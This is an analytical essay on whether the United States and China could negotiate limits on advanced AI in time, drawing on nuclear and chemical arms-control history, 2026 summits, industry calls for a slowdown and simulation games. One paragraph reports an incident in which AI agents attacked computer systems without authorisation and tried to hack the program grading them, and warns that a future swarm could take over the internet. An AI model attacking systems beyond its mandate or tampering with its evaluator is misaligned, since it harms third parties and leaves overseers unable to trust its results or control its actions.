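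The numerical limits lapsed because the political bargain behind them had weakened. China's arsenal, which the treaty did not cover, was growing, and this made a two-country deal less attractive to Washington. The war in Ukraine had also badly damaged relations with Moscow. An AI agreement between the United States and China could weaken for similar reasons if a third country caught up or a crisis broke out over Taiwan. Its limits should at least stay in force while the parties negotiate a replacement.

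The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026) argues that the United States is usually so eager to protect an agreement that it hesitates to act on violations and keeps complying long after its opponents have stopped. The INF Treaty partly supports this. The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty in 2014 but didn't withdraw until 2019. The withdrawal shows that the United States will eventually act, but a five-year delay would be disastrous if the violation were a secret attempt to build superintelligence.

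### How far AI resembles nuclear weapons

AI's civilian value makes the NPT's bargain harder to copy. A power station can run on uranium that would need much more enrichment before it could be used in a bomb, so the nuclear powers could share civilian technology while withholding weapons. With AI, the same models and chips can serve both purposes. AI's civilian benefits give a treaty more to offer its members, but they also mean that members would give up more by accepting strict limits.

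Software is also easy to copy. A spy who steals a bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium, but a spy who steals a trained model needs only enough chips to run it. Inspectors could watch chemical weapons being destroyed, but nobody could be sure that a state had deleted every copy of a model. This supports MIRI's case for stopping dangerous models before anyone trains them.

The speed of AI progress makes slow institutions more dangerous. Nuclear inspectors took about six years to get stronger powers after the discovery in Iraq, but the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stayed roughly the same in that time. AI training methods, however, become three times as efficient each year, so after six years a developer could match a given model with about 1/700 of the original compute.

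Coe and Vaynman observe that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden bombs change little when both sides already have many. If AI works the same way, two states with strong and roughly equal systems could tolerate looser inspections than two states with none. But a small violation could matter more with AI. The comparison holds only if a slightly better system doesn't give its owner a decisive advantage, and if the permitted systems are safe.

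The chemical industry's experience shows that companies can accept inspection, and even support it, if their rivals face the same rules. This is encouraging for AI, whose private development is usually counted as another weakness of the analogy, since governments ran the nuclear programmes themselves. Civilian laboratories may also contain fewer military secrets than government ones, although this advantage shrinks as armed forces come to depend on the companies' models. But AI companies would have more to lose than chemical manufacturers did, because a treaty would restrict their main product rather than a small part of their business.

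The best reason to take the nuclear analogy seriously is that chip production is concentrated. Coe and Vaynman explain that a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb, is easier to check than a ban on turning it into weapons. Production takes large, slow and conspicuous plants, while the later work is small and easy to disguise. AI is similar in that few factories can make advanced chips, but a small team can work on training methods almost anywhere. Chips also wear out, unlike uranium, which lasts practically for ever.

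However, the companies that control the supply of chips are in the United States and countries friendly to it. China would have to rely on its rival's goodwill, as the Soviet Union would have under the Baruch Plan, and has a strong incentive to build its own chip industry first. Once it succeeds, inspectors will have more factories to watch, including some in China, which is much harder to observe from outside.

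## Whether the United States, China and others would agree in time

Even a treaty with good clauses and reliable inspections would be useless if governments signed it after somebody had deployed the system. In Belfield's scenario, they have two years. The United States and China recently went 28 months between their first and second rounds of talks on AI. Their officials held the first in Geneva in May 2024, but after Trump returned to office the following January, the second never reached the agenda, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The next formal dialogue came in September 2026.

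### What the two governments agreed in 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). A few days later, China's foreign ministry announced that they had also agreed to hold a dialogue between governments on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). The United States had issued no similar statement when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed* the week after the visit. Speaking less formally, Treasury Secretary Bessent mentioned a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", and Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed possible guardrails.

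The September talks were part of the US-China trade negotiations and came a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called them the first AI dialogue within those negotiations. After the visit, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. China's list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), also includes a promise that the two armed forces will soon conclude a memorandum on crisis communication.

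*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two announcements side by side, and they are nearly identical. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's list uses "AI". A treaty would have to settle what the term covers, because a duty to report "super intelligence incidents" might apply to every AI system or only to systems that do not exist yet.

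Both texts commit the governments to "exchange views on risks and benefits", which obliges them only to attend a meeting. The incident channel is more practical, but Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it. By mid-November the governments still had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

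On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a first step towards the common tests that a treaty needs. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, they discussed superintelligence without defining it, BigGo Finance reported. The meeting's best-known result, the understanding about humans in military decisions, has no published text.

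| Summit | What both governments announced | What one side announced or officials only discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A relationship of "strategic stability" | An AI dialogue (China only), a protocol on non-state actors, guardrails |
| Washington, September | An AI dialogue and an incident channel | The name "super intelligence" (United States only) |
| Shenzhen, November | No joint text on AI | Minimal safeguards, humans in military decisions, shared testing methods |

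Nothing in the middle column limits what either country may build. Still, the two governments went from no official contact on AI to a standing dialogue in about four months, which is quick for diplomacy.

### How China describes the talks

Chinese officials present AI as something to develop and govern together. Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry's spokesperson, said in May that the two leading AI powers needed to promote the technology's development and improve its governance for the "common welfare of the international community". In September China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)). Xi pressed for cooperation again on the eve of the Shenzhen meeting (Stan's *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (2026)). None of these statements is an offer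 to stop training models.

The Fudan article is more specific about what China would want, calling chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity". Under American rules from January 2026, the US government takes part of the revenue from certain chip sales to China, and the chips must pass through the United States for testing. The article says these rules make China worry about tampering and back doors. China is therefore unlikely to build critical data centres on chips that Washington can withhold or alter.

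Scholars at Fudan University also noted that Bessent justified the talks by saying the United States was "in the lead". In their reading, he wanted to set the rules from a position of strength, and his emphasis on terrorists and criminals drew attention away from what the two states might do with AI. That emphasis makes talks easier to start, because neither government has to admit that it fears the other. But it leaves out the problem of rival states deploying AI.

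The Fudan scholars doubt that the American lead is large. In March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer. Such a small gap could make a joint freeze more acceptable to China, which would have less to lose by stopping where it stood. Washington, which estimates its lead at six months, might find a freeze less acceptable because it would stop the lead from widening. The scholars expect slow, technical talks on one issue at a time, with no early breakthrough. That expectation is realistic, but such talks may take longer than two years.

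### The companies' calls for a slowdown

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) describes the argument that followed. Within a week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down.

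Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The second was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

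His plan has three steps, and Anthropic promised only the first:

| Step | What it involves | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts work inside the company with access like an employee's | Anthropic, which committed itself at once |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | The companies, with legal help from governments |
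| Global coordination | Democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian states | Governments |

The first step helps others see what a company is doing but does not slow the company down. The second step would slow companies down, but competitors that agree to hold back a product may break competition law. This is one reason they need a government's help. Amodei added that pacing does not mean halting training.

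Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, but their responses did not bind them. At the end of September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company could follow rules like these while building as fast as it can.

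The last step in Amodei's plan involves China, though he says the steps need not happen in order. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He also called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In December he said he would support a pause if it were verifiable, global and included China (Betz, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, 2026). These positions are compatible if he considers such a pause very unlikely. Better verification could therefore change what the head of a leading AI company is willing to support.

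The export controls are a serious obstacle to Amodei's plan. He promises that pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI", but Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse that kind of deal. Chinese scholars also remember that Anthropic published a report during the May summit urging the United States to slow China's AI development. If the companies want China to join a slowdown, they will probably have to accept somewhat looser controls or offer something else of similar value.

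### Reasons to doubt a deal

Trump is the most immediate obstacle. He has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026)). In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, welcomed the new dialogue but warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026)). Better inspection technology would not remove this objection. Advocates also cannot wait for another president, because a two-year window that opened in December 2026 would close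 a few weeks before Trump's term ends.

Distrust goes beyond the two leaders. Around the May summit, the United States sanctioned Chinese firms for supplying satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces, and accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" theft of AI models (Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026)). If American officials believe that China can copy their models, they will expect a freeze under a treaty to give China time to catch up. Washington also tightened its restrictions on advanced chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, and the dispute over them remained unresolved afterwards (Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026)). Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought these restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal would test the improvement in relations.

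The AI companies also have a lot of money at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for restraint. Karpf agrees with Amodei that competition is dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Commercial pressure might sometimes favor a deal, however, because a slowdown that applied to everyone would protect the leading company's position. The leader may therefore support a slowdown sincerely and also profit from it. Companies that are behind have more reason to resist.

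### Reasons for optimism

The U.S. and Chinese governments already fear some of the same things. Neither wants criminals to obtain models that could disrupt the financial system, and neither would gain from an AI system that escaped its developer. Officials can learn to work together on these dangers, although shared fear alone does not make a binding limit attractive.

The new channels may outlast the friendly mood between the presidents. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before a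 crisis begins. The 2024 dialogue lapsed after a single meeting, so second and third meetings held on schedule would be better evidence that the new channels will last than another summit would.

Public concern could also push American politicians towards a deal. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Coxon's resignation message had 172 million views in little more than a week. But people who view a message won't necessarily vote on the issue, and those who want safety rules at home may still oppose a treaty with China. Chinese leaders have less reason to expect popular anger if they refuse to slow down. In an Ipsos survey in 2024, 83% of respondents in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States.

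### Other states and the United Nations

Other governments have mostly sought a say in global AI governance rather than a limit on how powerful AI may become. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. It acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm but imposed no obligations. At a later summit in Paris in 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement.

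The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 countries, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, which are the ones a pre-deployment agreement would most need to cover.

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly global dialogue in August 2025, and restricted the panel to non-military matters. A month earlier, China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. The United States, by contrast, has asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. A country that wants global rules can therefore find support more easily in China than in the United States, which may make Americans even more suspicious of such rules.

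Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes a General Assembly process to verify frontier AI. States most exposed to biological and cyber attacks would have a central role in setting test standards. This would be fairer than letting the United States and China decide alone, and outside experts could supply inspectors whom neither country controlled. But a process involving nearly 200 governments would be very unlikely to finish before a two-year deadline. It would be more useful for preparing standards that the United States and China could adopt early and other states could adopt later.

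### How long treaties take

Past negotiations suggest how much of the necessary work could fit into Belfield's two years:

| Agreement | Talks began | Signed | Years to signature | Years until in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1958 | 1963 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965 | 1968 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| SALT I missile agreements | 1969 | 1972 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| INF Treaty | 1981 | 1987 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
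| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 1993 | 12.8 | 17.1 |
| New START | 2009 | 2010 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

Only New START would have met a two-year deadline. Its negotiators could reuse definitions and inspection methods from a 1991 treaty, and both countries had years of practice with them. An AI treaty has no such predecessor. If AI progress continues at twice its old pace, the deadline may be closer to one year, and even New START would have come into force too late. The table also makes timely agreement look more likely than it is, because it includes only talks that succeeded. NATO and the Warsaw Pact discussed troop cuts in central Europe from 1973 to 1989 without reaching an agreement.

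Governments can move faster if they don't insist on a full treaty. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests once talks on a ban began, and within about three months the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing, without a treaty or inspectors. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. A similar pause for AI could give governments time to negotiate, and it would not need the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate. But a state could use the pause to prepare in secret, as the Soviet Union did before its sudden return to testing. The United States and China would therefore need at least the simplest checks from the first day, such as counting chips and watching the power supply of large data centres.

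### Clauses held ready for a crisis

A crisis can greatly shorten negotiations when much of the work is already done. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. That summer, experts in Vienna took about four weeks to draft a convention requiring states to give early warning of nuclear accidents, and it came into force in October. They worked quickly partly because the IAEA had published guidelines the year before, which governments had shown little interest in making binding until the accident.

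This precedent is the best argument for drafting AI clauses now, even though neither the United States nor China would sign them. But it is a limited precedent, because reporting accidents is a small burden for a state, whereas accepting a limit on training could mean losing a valuable lead in AI. Having a text ready would save lawyers and engineers time, but the states would still have to agree on what each must give up.

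Drafters could begin with matters that don't depend on which country is ahead. They could define a training run, write the incident report form, and list what inspectors may bring into a data centre. They could also prepare a temporary freeze, perhaps for 90 days, with instructions for starting and ending it. They should leave numerical limits blank until they are needed, because methods improve too quickly for today's figures to remain useful. For clauses that do depend on who is ahead, they could write separate versions for a large American lead, near equality and a Chinese lead.

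Drafting in advance is also politically risky. If a government publishes its terms early, its rival may treat them as the starting point and ask for more. Chinese officials might see an American draft as a plan to contain China, and American officials might see a UN draft as the global governance that Kratsios rejects. Unofficial groups of Chinese and Western experts are better placed to write the first draft, because either government can disown it.

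Not every crisis will help the two countries agree. An accident that harms both might bring them together, as Chernobyl did with the United States and the Soviet Union, but one that officials trace to a rival's laboratory could lead to accusations or an attack. The incident channel could make cooperation more likely if each side used it promptly and honestly, so the two governments should test it with a false alarm before they need it.

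### What simulation games suggest

Researchers have simulated negotiations over advanced AI many times. In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the future of AI, players represent governments and AI companies and decide what to build, whom to trust and what to keep secret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes the lessons of 43 games held over four years.

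Players repeatedly made international agreements but had trouble making them last. This fits the history of arms control, in which states often sign agreements more easily than they keep them. Races between the players were destabilising, weak cybersecurity let rivals take what a leader had built, and unexpected crises could change the whole direction of a game. The facilitators concluded that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. In the exercises that Abecassis joined, by contrast, American and Chinese teams often turned to secret sabotage.

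These games are weak evidence about what governments would do. The facilitators drew on their own experience instead of comparing groups under controlled conditions. They also helped write the rules, so a finding that races end badly partly reflects how dangerous the designers made racing. Players know that the danger is real within the game, while a president may not believe in the danger of real AI. Players also don't risk losing an election or a fortune by cooperating. Even if the 43 games were a random sample and half had ended in a lasting agreement, the true share could be from about 35% to 65%.

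Negotiators would learn more from games if organisers ran them as experiments. Organisers could give every group of players the same crisis, give half the groups a draft agreement at the start, and record how many groups sign an agreement and keep to it. If a draft raised the share of groups reaching a lasting agreement from 30% to 70%, about 24 games with a draft and 24 without would probably be enough to detect the effect. Detecting a rise from 40% to 60% would take nearly 100 of each. At the pace of *Intelligence Rising*, running that many games would take 18 years, so several institutes would have to share the work and use the same rules.
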